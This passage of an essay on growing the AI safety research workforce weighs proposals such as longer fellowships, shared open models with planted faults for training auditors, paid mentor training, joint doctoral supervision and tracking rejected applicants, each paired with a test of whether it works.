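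Longer extensions would give some fellows time to fail at a problem of their own and choose a better one. In *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, MATS already offers salaried residents research computing with no preset cap. A programme could reserve a second year for fellows who propose a problem their mentor did not suggest. The same money might train several new people, which is a strong objection if time is short. To test whether the extra year is worth the money, the programme could assign it by lottery among fellows who only just qualify. If, three years later, those who got the extra year were no more likely to be leading projects or mentoring than those who did not, the money would be better spent on new fellows.

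Several programmes could also share a few small open models in which researchers have planted known faults. Mentors could then check beginners' work against the known faults, and two groups that disagreed could repeat each other's experiments. The phage group neglected dormant viruses, and trainees may likewise come to ignore any problem that the chosen models do not have. The programmes should therefore replace some of the models every year and test fellows on a larger one they have never seen. If fellows who trained on the shared models found its faults no more often than other fellows, what they learned would not have carried over to the new model.

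Paid mentor training would target the number that matters most in the supply model. A programme could pay promising alumni to supervise one fellow each for a cohort, with an experienced mentor sitting in on some meetings and discussing them afterwards. This would take time from experienced mentors, who are in shortest supply and may be unable to explain what they do well. Early papers would be a poor measure of success, since Ma and colleagues found that ranking mentors by them gave the wrong order. It would be better to count the training as a success only if the trained alumni are mentoring on their own two years later and reviewers who do not know who supervised whom rate their fellows' research plans as highly as those of other fellows.

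Joint supervision of doctorates would pair a professor with a researcher at a company or safety institute, and guarantee the student several months a year with models the university cannot provide. The company could withdraw access or delay an unflattering paper, which would hurt the student most. A written agreement should therefore let the student finish the thesis on open models if necessary. Universities should count how many joint students lose access or have a result held back, and track how long they take to finish. If these students graduate later than others and could have done the same work on open models, the arrangement is not worth its complications.

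Every fellowship should also track the applicants it rejects, as MATS could do with its waiting list, and ask their permission on the application form. The main difficulty is sample size. If a programme compares 60 fellows with 60 people from its waiting list, and about half of each group go into research, chance alone could produce a gap of 18 percentage points. With 300 in each group, that gap falls to about eight points, so programmes would have to combine several cohorts. The tracking fails if the programme loses touch with many more rejected applicants than fellows. If it can trace most of both groups and they do equally well, the fellowship is mainly selecting people who would have succeeded anyway.
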